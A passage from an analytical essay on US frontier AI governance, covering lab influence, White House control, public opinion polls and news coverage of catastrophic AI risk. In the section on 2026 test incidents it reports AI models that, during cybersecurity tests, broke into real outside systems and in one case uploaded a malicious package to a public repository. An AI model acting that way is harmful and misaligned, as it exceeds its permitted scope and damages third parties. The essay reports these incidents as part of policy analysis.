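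### Did the labs keep what mattered most to them?

A defender of the monopoly theory could reply that only the policy tools changed. Labs have put up with reporting duties, reviews and even a few weeks of restrictions, but neither president created a general licensing system, and most labs did not want one.

The labs' public positions partly support this. Gao (2026) compared them in August for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*. OpenAI wanted Congress to set one national safety standard that overrode state laws. Google proposed an independent body, supported by industry and overseen by the government, to check voluntary safety audits. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia belonged to a group that opposed early restrictions on models themselves. Anthropic wanted mandatory tests and independent evaluation, and supported giving the government power to block dangerous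 releases. The comparison does not cover xAI.

Three of these four labs preferred something short of licensing in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had both changed position since 2023, when OpenAI's Sam Altman asked Congress for licensing and Anthropic's Jack Clark opposed it. Anthropic protested against the June directive but said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law. The bill it later circulated in Congress would have limited that power by requiring the government to go to court first.

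The lack of a licensing system is still weak evidence that the labs got their way. Most products do not need a license, so the lack of one for AI needs no special explanation. A president would also have trouble creating a licensing system alone, given how far the Commerce Department had to stretch export law to cover two models. Only Congress could clearly authorize one, and it has been deadlocked on AI, partly because the labs disagree with each other.

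By December 2026 OpenAI had also not gotten the national standard it wanted, and Anthropic had not gotten the law it wanted on blocking releases. If the labs had controlled federal policy, at least one of these proposals should have made progress. The record is compatible with the narrower claim that only the companies opposed to binding rules controlled it. But those companies would be just a faction of the industry, and Nvidia and Meta also failed to get Congress to override state laws.

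The government also took part in approving access to new models. For 18 days, Anthropic legally needed a license before any foreigner could use its newest models. OpenAI had no such legal duty, but it waited for officials to approve its customers. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that companies now knew the department had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path, according to S&P Global (2026). A lab that has heard this may treat a voluntary review much like a license requirement.

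The labs did keep their freedom to release most models without asking anyone. The restrictions were also brief, and both companies had their models on general sale within about a month of the first letter. The reply is right that the labs kept something valuable, but officials could change the terms by letter.

### Control by the White House

The sequence fits control by the White House better than control by the labs. Policy turned sharply both when a new president arrived and when that president changed his position. White House control also explains why the labs' success varied. They did well in May 2026, when their complaints matched Trump's worry about China, and badly in June, when officials were worried about security.

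By September the president's mood had changed again. On the 29th he signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and six companies signed the Joint Commitment. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Yet the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

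The president and a few officials had the power to decide, but they did not always have a common plan. Kessler told the committee that other agencies had not reviewed the letter to Anthropic. Gao reported that in August no single official was in charge of AI regulation, and the national cyber director and the secretaries of the treasury and commerce were leading the work together.

Companies could still influence those officials. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns about Anthropic's models with the White House before the letter went out. Kessler would not confirm this and said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call." If the report is right, Amazon's access to the White House helped take Anthropic's products off the market, even though Amazon is an investor in Anthropic. That would be an example of corporate influence, but not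 of a closed group protecting its members.

The labs may also gain influence over when the government steps in next. After the controls ended, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for rating methods of bypassing safeguards. It would score how much a method adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Governments have no agreed standard for this. If officials adopt the scale, the companies will have helped define what counts as an emergency.

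Members of Congress had little part in these decisions. At Kessler's hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that applied to everyone. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House asking it to explain its standards for judging models and its grounds for the controls on Anthropic, but their letter did not lead to the framework's publication.

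### How much one election can undo

The reporting duty that Biden imposed on AI companies by executive order lasted less than 15 months and ended within hours of the next president taking office. The insiders who governed nuclear technology held their power much more securely, because it came from laws that only Congress could repeal.

Revoking an order does not erase everything that followed from it. Trump's officials had to review the actions taken under Biden's order one by one, and the testing center survived under a new name. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations also outlasted the federal reporting duty because California put the same figure in SB 53. A president cannot revoke a state law, so Trump's order against state laws could only threaten them.

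The president who takes office in January 2029 could cancel Executive Order 14409 on the first day, publish the secret framework, or replace voluntary review with something stricter. Labs can also lose what they have without an election, as Anthropic did within three days of a launch. This gives them a practical reason to want rules in law, since companies that depend on selling new models would want to know in advance when the government can stop them. OpenAI asked for "a repeatable process", and four days later, on the day the controls ended, Anthropic asked for rules "codified in strong regulation". Both companies may also sincerely believe that such rules would make AI safer.

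## Opinion polls

If a closed group governs frontier AI, it should benefit from public indifference, as the nuclear insiders did. In recent polls, most Americans want more AI regulation, but almost none name AI as the country's main problem. The first result measures which policy people prefer, and the second measures the issue's salience, or how important they think it is compared with others.

### Support for regulation

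In June and July 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,320 adults whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Sixty-eight percent said too little, 22 percent about the right amount and 8 percent too much, according to the center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026). The center had interviewed mostly the same people in February and March, when 65 percent said too little. That increase is within the margin of error.

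Other pollsters get similar results. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens around the start of April and found that 48 percent wanted AI "much more regulated" and 27 percent wanted it somewhat more regulated. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Navigator Research, 2026), published on October 21, reports that 66 percent wanted more regulation, up six points since December 2025, and 12 percent wanted less. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) reports that a University of Southern California survey, published on November 2, the day before the midterm elections, also found that most Americans want more regulation.

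People who say they want AI regulated may have many different concerns in mind. Annenberg's respondents most often expected harm to privacy (69 percent), children's safety online (61 percent) and jobs (58 percent). Someone with those worries may have no opinion on how the government should test frontier models.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found that 86 percent of adults supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9 percent were opposed. Given four options for how quickly companies should develop AI, 47 percent wanted them to slow down and 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Neither of the two main networks of AI super PACs supports a halt, so the large minority of the public who want one have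 very little financial backing for their position.

Two larger surveys also found that most adults think AI is moving too fast. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February, in which 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, in which 64 percent said the same about AI development in the United States.

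### One question repeated since 2021

Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who felt more concerned was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in 2022. It rose to 52 percent in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and was 51 percent in 2024, 50 percent in 2025 and 52 percent in June 2026. The June 2026 survey sampled 3,488 adults and had a margin of error of 1.8 points (Pew Research Center (2026)).

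Federal policy changed direction repeatedly after 2023, while this number moved by no more than two points. A change in public concern is therefore unlikely to explain those reversals.

But a question about the balance between excitement and concern cannot show whether people who were already concerned have become more so, and some may have. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that the share of Americans angry about AI rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026. A yearly Bentley University and Gallup survey also found that attitudes worsened in 2026, especially among young adults, after two years of improvement (Gallup).

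### Trust in companies, government and the parties

Americans do not trust AI companies much, and many trust the government even less. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In Pew's February survey, 59 percent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 67 percent had little or none in the government to regulate it effectively. In Gallup's June poll on institutions in general (Gallup 2026), 20 percent had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in large technology companies, compared with 27 percent for the presidency and 9 percent for Congress.

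Navigator's respondents trusted independent experts, outside both government and the industry, more than any other group to regulate AI. People seem willing to leave AI to specialists as long as they do not work for the labs, so public opinion may not break up a group of specialists. However, many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked for a lab.

The table compares the parties in percentages. A minus sign means Republicans were more likely than Democrats to hold the view.

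| View | Poll | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg | Feb.–March 2026 | 77 | 53 | 24 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg | June–July 2026 | 80 | 58 | 22 |
| AI is developing too quickly | AP-NORC | Sept. 2026 | 76 | 54 | 22 |
| AI needs more regulation | Navigator | Oct. 2026 | 74 | 61 | 13 |
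| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI | Pew | 2024 | 54 | 70 | −16 |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI | Pew | Feb. 2026 | 74 | 61 | 13 |
| Little or no confidence in companies to act responsibly | Pew | 2024 | 59 | 60 | −1 |
| Little or no confidence in companies to act responsibly | Pew | Feb. 2026 | 65 | 53 | 12 |

Most people in both parties want more regulation. There is no good evidence that the parties are moving apart on this. Annenberg's two-point change could easily be sampling error, given samples of about 650 Democrats and 510 Republicans, and the two waves were only four months apart.

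Republicans and Democrats have moved apart on trust. In 2024, under Joe Biden, Republicans were more doubtful than Democrats that the government could regulate AI, but by 2026, under Donald Trump, Democrats were more doubtful. These answers probably depend as much on who is president as on anything regulators have done. The new partisan gap in trust in AI companies is harder to explain. Republicans may have come to see the industry as friendly to Trump, but this cannot be confirmed from Pew's data.

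Neither party has gained much from the issue. In July, 51 percent of adults told Pew Research Center that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent said neither party could do a good job. Thirty-one percent approved of how Trump was handling AI. Someone who wants stricter rules for the labs may therefore not know which party to vote for.

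### How few people name AI as a top problem

Gallup regularly asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Respondents answer in their own words and can name more than one problem. In July 2026, Gallup (2026) put the question to 1,200 adults. Twenty-eight percent named the government or poor leadership, 12 percent immigration, and 11 percent inflation or the high cost of living. The closest category to AI, the advancement of computers or technology, got less than half a percent. Its highest figure in the first seven months of the year was 1 percent, in April.

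About 68% of Annenberg's respondents thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, but fewer than 6 of Gallup's 1,200 respondents named technology as a top problem. These results are compatible. Most people also want the government to inspect restaurants, but very few would call restaurant inspection the country's biggest problem.

Gallup's results may understate concern about AI, because Gallup could classify an answer about machines taking jobs as unemployment. But only 1 percent of respondents named unemployment in July, so counting all of those answers as concern about AI would hardly change the results.

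AI seems much more urgent when pollsters bring it up. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported a Fox News poll from May in which 40 percent of registered voters said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 37 percent said very urgent. In another poll, reported in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* (Harbath), 81 percent of voters said it was essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. Respondents did not have to rank AI against other issues, so they could call it important without putting it ahead of anything else.

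Polls that ask about several issues avoid this problem. According to Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026), the economy, health care and the war with Iran led Gallup's list of voters' priorities just before the November elections. An AP-NORC survey also put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). AI is becoming more important to voters, but from a very low starting point. Navigator found that more people now want the president and Congress to make it a priority, though it still ranks below inflation.

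### Wording, knowledge and sponsors

Annenberg's survey of February and March found that 65 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. A Quinnipiac poll released on March 30 found that 74 percent thought it was not doing enough (Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Annenberg let people answer "about the right amount", and 26 percent did. Quinnipiac asked only whether the government was doing enough, so people with no strong view had no middle answer. The two polls also had different samples, so the wording may not explain the whole nine-point difference.

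Comparing a pollster's results with its own earlier ones is safer. Quinnipiac's figure rose five points in a year, from 69 percent in April 2025 (Quinnipiac University Poll (2025)).

Mentioning a benefit of weaker rules can also reduce support for strict ones. Rutgers asked people to choose between strict regulation because of AI's risks and minimal regulation to promote innovation. Fifty-nine percent chose strict regulation and 25 percent chose minimal, compared with 86 percent who supported safety standards in Quinnipiac's poll. Quinnipiac's question also mentioned a drawback, slower development, but "independent safety standards" sounds more moderate than strict regulation.

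Many people also know little about AI or AI policy. In Annenberg's summer survey, 24 percent had heard little or nothing about AI. When the center asked in the spring whether the federal government or the states should lead in regulating AI, 52 percent chose the federal government, 15 percent chose the states, and 33 percent were unsure. Thirty percent could not say how AI would affect American competition with China, which is one of the main reasons companies and officials give for opposing strict rules.

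Advocacy groups can write questions that favor their own position. Public Citizen (2026), which wants stricter regulation, collected AI polls in an April memo. A January 2024 poll in the memo, from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, found that 76 percent of voters preferred a candidate who supports regulating AI because of its risks. The question gave a reason to regulate, so the figure probably overstates how many voters would choose a candidate on this basis without prompting. Another poll in the memo is more useful because it compared 40 industries, and people often favor more regulation of many industries at once. It found that AI was the industry Americans most wanted to regulate.

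Sponsors probably did not create the basic majority. Navigator also publishes advice on political messaging, but its 66 percent is close to Annenberg's 68. In 2025 Gallup worked with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google head Eric Schmidt, and still found majorities for government regulation and independent expert testing (Gallup).

### Whether public opinion reaches officials

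On September 29, 2026, six companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House. The next day, Quinnipiac reported that 86 percent of adults wanted to require AI developers to meet safety standards. Congress had passed no such requirement by December. This gap between opinion and policy could mean that a closed group ignores the public, but it could also result from deadlock in Congress or from voters who favor regulation but do not pressure their representatives.

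The low salience of AI makes the last explanation plausible. It also fits Culpepper's argument that business does best on issues most voters ignore.

Congressional staff seem to have noticed how little AI matters to voters. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), an April survey of senior staff, 6 percent named AI or data centers among the three issues that would matter most to voters in November, while 93 percent named inflation. Democratic and Republican staff gave almost the same answers on AI. An office that expects voters to decide on other issues risks little by ignoring a 68 percent majority. The survey predates the government's June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI models, so staff may have changed their minds since.

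Even when a policy matches public opinion, the public may not have influenced it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed ban on state AI laws, but the following spring only 15 percent of Annenberg's respondents wanted states to take the lead. People can want federal leadership and still object to a ban on state laws, but public demand for state regulation was not strong enough to explain such a lopsided vote.

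Showing influence would require evidence that officials learned what the public wanted and acted differently as a result. Schiff's finding that public tweets about AI came before tweets by members of Congress is some evidence of influence on what members pay attention to, but it doesn't address their decisions. For a stronger test, a researcher could send randomly selected state legislators poll results from their own districts and compare their votes on AI bills with those of colleagues who weren't sent results.

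Opposition to data centers is the clearest case of public opinion on AI becoming policy. In Annenberg's surveys, the share of adults who opposed new data centers in their area rose from 49 to 61 percent in four months, and 44 percent were strongly opposed by the summer. In November, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. The national majority for regulating AI was larger than the majority against data centers, but nobody could vote directly on how the government reviews frontier models.

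## News coverage of catastrophic AI risk

Hardly anyone tells Gallup that AI is the country's main problem, yet warnings that it could kill everyone have several times filled the news for weeks. These bursts of coverage could mean that outsiders can influence how AI is governed, since nuclear power's insiders lost control once their critics had the country's attention. They could also mean very little, if reporters move on and the same people stay in charge. Deciding between these interpretations requires knowing when coverage rose and what officials did next.

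### Downs's issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) that Americans seldom pay close attention to one domestic problem for long, even if it remains unsolved. He described a five-stage cycle that begins with the pre-problem stage, when conditions are bad and some experts are alarmed, but most people have not noticed. Then a dramatic event brings "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm", in which people are frightened but confident that the country can fix the problem quickly.

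In the third stage, people gradually learn that a solution would cost a lot of money and require sacrifices from those who benefit from the way things are. Drivers, for example, cause much of the smog they complain about. Interest declines in the fourth stage, as some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and avoid thinking about the problem, and others get bored. By then another issue is usually entering its own second stage. In the post-problem stage, the original issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals.

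Downs thought that any new institutions, programs and policies the government created during the burst of interest "almost always persist" after interest declines and often have some effect. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which still existed in 1972 although poverty had faded as a public issue. But the Community Services Administration replaced it in 1975, and Congress abolished that agency in 1981.

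*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested Downs's theory on 2,071 changes to federal organizations between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In five areas the government was more active after the peak than before it, by 66 percent on average, which supports Downs. One of the five, education, peaked in the 1970s, the last decade in the paper's table, so it had no later period to compare. But agencies often did not survive in their original form. In commerce, for example, replacements of existing bodies rose from 38 percent of all changes in the 1930s to 76 percent in the 1940s. The American AI testing center, now on its third name, fits this pattern better than it fits Downs's theory.

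Catastrophic AI risk only partly fits Downs's theory of the issue-attention cycle. He expected the cycle mainly with problems that hurt a minority, result from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are not exciting in themselves. AI benefits powerful people, but nobody has yet suffered the catastrophe. Extinction is an exciting subject, but there is nothing to film, so reporters need a letter, a summit or an accident to write about.

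### What researchers have counted

Published counts of news coverage of catastrophic AI risk do not appear to extend to 2026, and they do not form a continuous series from 2023. According to *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), there is still relatively little large-scale research on how people discuss AI.

On June 8, 2023, Nerlich searched the news database Nexis for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk" (*Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, 2023). Such coverage had risen noticeably from about 2017, well before ChatGPT. Nerlich did not count all articles on AI, so the search cannot show what share of them concerned existential risk. It would also miss articles that used the word "extinction" instead.

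Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, provide the best estimate of how much AI news coverage mentions existential risk. They collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from national news sites in 27 countries and used a language model to list and sort the harms in each. Of the 16,312 articles that described a harm, 7.24 percent described an existential risk, such as human extinction or loss of control over AI. That is about 2.8 percent of all the articles collected. About half of the articles on harms described harms to society, such as lost jobs and election deception. Right-leaning outlets covered existential risk slightly more than left-leaning ones, in 9.1 percent of their articles on harms compared with 6.8 percent.

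This estimate is rough. Paywalls and dead links kept the team from reading about three-quarters of the articles they had selected, and the model put about 15 percent of a test sample in clearly wrong categories. The team also classed help with building biological weapons as a content safety problem, although many people would call it a catastrophic risk. An average over almost three years would not show any short bursts of coverage.

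Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, covers one newspaper, the *Wall Street Journal*, through December 2025. The share of its articles containing both an AI term and a risk term rose from 0.31 percent in 2016 to 7.70 percent in 2025, with the sharpest increase after 2022. The risk terms include common words such as "fear" and "crisis", so an article that mentions AI and stock market fears could be counted. Shen used software to group the articles into 18 topics and checked the 20 most typical articles in each. In four topics, no more than three of the 20 discussed a harm from AI.

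Shen then matched the topics to seven kinds of risk, and the one covering unsafe and failing AI systems received no weight. The *Journal* still covered the subject, since the sample includes a headline about a "Godfather of AI" who is as worried as ever about human extinction. The method was too coarse to pick out such articles.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compared coverage in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Language about danger became about a quarter more common, but from a low level.

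| Count | Outlets | Period | Method | Result | Existential risk as share of AI coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nerlich | English-language news in Nexis | 2005 to June 2023 | Search for "existential risk" and AI | More than 2,000 articles, about 200 of them in British newspapers | Not given |
| *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* | 18 news sites, 5,846 articles | Six months before and after ChatGPT's launch | Language about danger | Rose from 1.76% to 2.19% | Not given |
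| Allaham and colleagues | 168 news sites in 27 countries | January 2022 to October 2024 | 41 AI keywords, then sorting by a language model | About 1,180 articles on existential risk | About 2.8% |
| Shen | *Wall Street Journal* | 2016 to 2025 | At least one of 33 AI terms and one of 139 risk terms | Rose from 0.31% to 7.70% of all articles | Not given |

### The bursts of 2023

Nerlich links the surge in coverage in spring 2023 to the March letter calling for a pause in training, the May 30 statement on extinction, and neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google. Newspapers reported in early May that Hinton had left and was warning about the technology. In June, *Time* put "The End of Humanity" on its cover, according to Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*.

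The best evidence for autumn 2023 is one of Shen's four daily measures of AI news. Shen labels it misinformation, but it is based on a topic that mixes elections, government policy and AI regulation. Its peaks from 2021 onward coincide with events including President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, and the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the British AI summit two days later. Other peaks coincide with progress on the EU's AI Act and companies' voluntary safeguards. Coverage of AI policy therefore rose when officials and companies acted, but this measure cannot show whether coverage of extinction risk also rose.

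### The test incidents of 2026

After 2023, the evidence for bursts of coverage is mostly journalists' impressions. Kurtz wrote in *Apocalypse Now?* (October 2025) that the media were "suddenly freaking out" about AI, and cited a *New York Times* essay on how it might end the world.

The next burst of coverage followed disclosures by the labs that began in July 2026 with OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One of them, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic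 concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt to hide what they had done.

CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and the *Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

By mid-September, several writers were criticizing the coverage. The French media critic Thibault Prévost called the previous week another great moment of media panic that pleased the industry (*L'IA va tous nous tuer*, 2026). Bode accused the technology industry of talking reporters into weeks of doomsday stories (*Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, 2026). Lennard argued that talk of a choice between apocalypse and redemption drew attention away from data centers and AI weapons (*Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing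 Harms of AI*, 2026). Linehan mainly faulted the coverage for giving readers too few answers (*Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, 2026).

These writers' columns are good evidence that the coverage was heavy enough to annoy people. None of the writers counted articles, so the columns cannot show whether the burst of coverage in September 2026 was bigger than the one in spring 2023, or how quickly the later burst faded.

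The suspicion that the industry welcomed the panic is only partly convincing. Talk of extinction can make a company's product seem powerful, but the stories also involved actual break-ins, and few companies want customers to know that their products accidentally hacked someone.

### Reporters' sources

Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, found that 67 percent of the people quoted in a sample of *New York Times* articles on AI from January to March 2024 worked in the commercial technology industry. Of everyone the articles mentioned, 61 percent worked in that industry and 3.5 percent in civil society organizations. The articles tended to present industry employees simply as experts and people from elsewhere as skeptics. One article called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert".

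Companies, investors and consultancies had held only 39 percent of the seats at the Senate's private forums a few months earlier, so by this rough comparison senators heard from a wider range of people than *Times* readers did. But Barakat's sample covers three months of one newspaper, and it includes all AI news, even routine business stories that naturally quote the company involved. Sources for articles on catastrophic risk could be quite different.

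British coverage had a similar slant before ChatGPT. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a 2018 study that found nearly 60 percent of articles on AI were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

News coverage that relies on industry sources is not always friendly to the industry. *Less hype, more drama*, a University of Manchester study of three newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023, found their reporting more critical than many people assume. The newspapers still often presented AI's advance as inevitable, an idea Leach also found in the Senate hearings.

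Freethink argues that the debate on AI risk is narrow for another reason: two small communities shaped it, effective altruists and "rationalists", who try to improve their own reasoning. If so, a reporter who looks beyond the companies may still be calling people who know one another.

Reporters learned about most of the 2026 break-ins because a company chose to disclose them or confirmed them when asked. Better sourcing would not end this dependence on companies, because when a model misbehaves in a private test, the lab may be the only one with the logs.

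### What each burst left behind

The table sets each burst beside what came next. The order of events does not prove that coverage caused any of the results.

| Burst | What came next | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open letters, March and May 2023 | Companies' voluntary commitments to President Biden, July 2023 | No pause in training, and no licensing law |
| Biden's order and the Bletchley summit, October and November 2023 | A duty to report on the largest models, and testing institutes in Britain and the United States | President Trump revoked the duty in January 2025; both institutes survive |
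| October 2025 | Trump's order against state AI laws and New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | New York legislators had already passed their bill in June 2025 |
| Test incidents, July to September 2026 | Joint Commitment at the White House, September; more money for Britain's institute, October; detailed bills in Congress | No means of enforcing the commitment, and no federal law |

The case that frontier AI governance is open to outsiders is strongest for 2023. Within months, warnings that had mostly circulated among specialists reached heads of government. In September, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement in her annual address. US senators invited union leaders and critics to private meetings that might not have happened otherwise.

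But many of the people attracting this attention were already insiders. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the May statement, governments organized the Bletchley summit, and labs made most of the 2026 disclosures. In 2023 the labs' leaders helped publicize the risk and were then among the first people officials consulted. Baumgartner and Jones argue that governments both create and destroy institutions as issues rise and recede, so a burst of attention can establish a group of insiders as easily as break one up.

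*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found little strong evidence that the best-known warnings of AI catastrophe had increased public interest in AI regulation. It suggests that people avoid reminders of death, misjudge exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unconnected to their own lives. This avoidance resembles Downs's fourth stage, in which people suppress a threatening thought, but it may begin before they have paid much attention to the danger.

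No count shows that attention has faded, so the opposite claim, that insiders take over once it fades, rests on an unproven assumption. The share of *Wall Street Journal* articles containing both AI and risk words was far higher in 2025 than before ChatGPT's release, and public concern about AI has held steady since 2023. Stories about extinction may still have become rarer between bursts of coverage while stories about AI's other risks multiplied.

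The later history of the institutions set up in 2023 also gives this claim only limited support. A change of president ended the reporting duty Biden had imposed, and the White House tightened its own control over the American testing center. Britain's institute kept working through quieter periods and still publishes findings that labs dislike, which is close to what Downs expected to remain after a burst of public attention.

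Some important decisions did not follow a burst of coverage. California's SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025, about two weeks before Kurtz noticed that the media were suddenly alarmed. The export controls on Anthropic's models came in June 2026, before the test incidents received heavy coverage.
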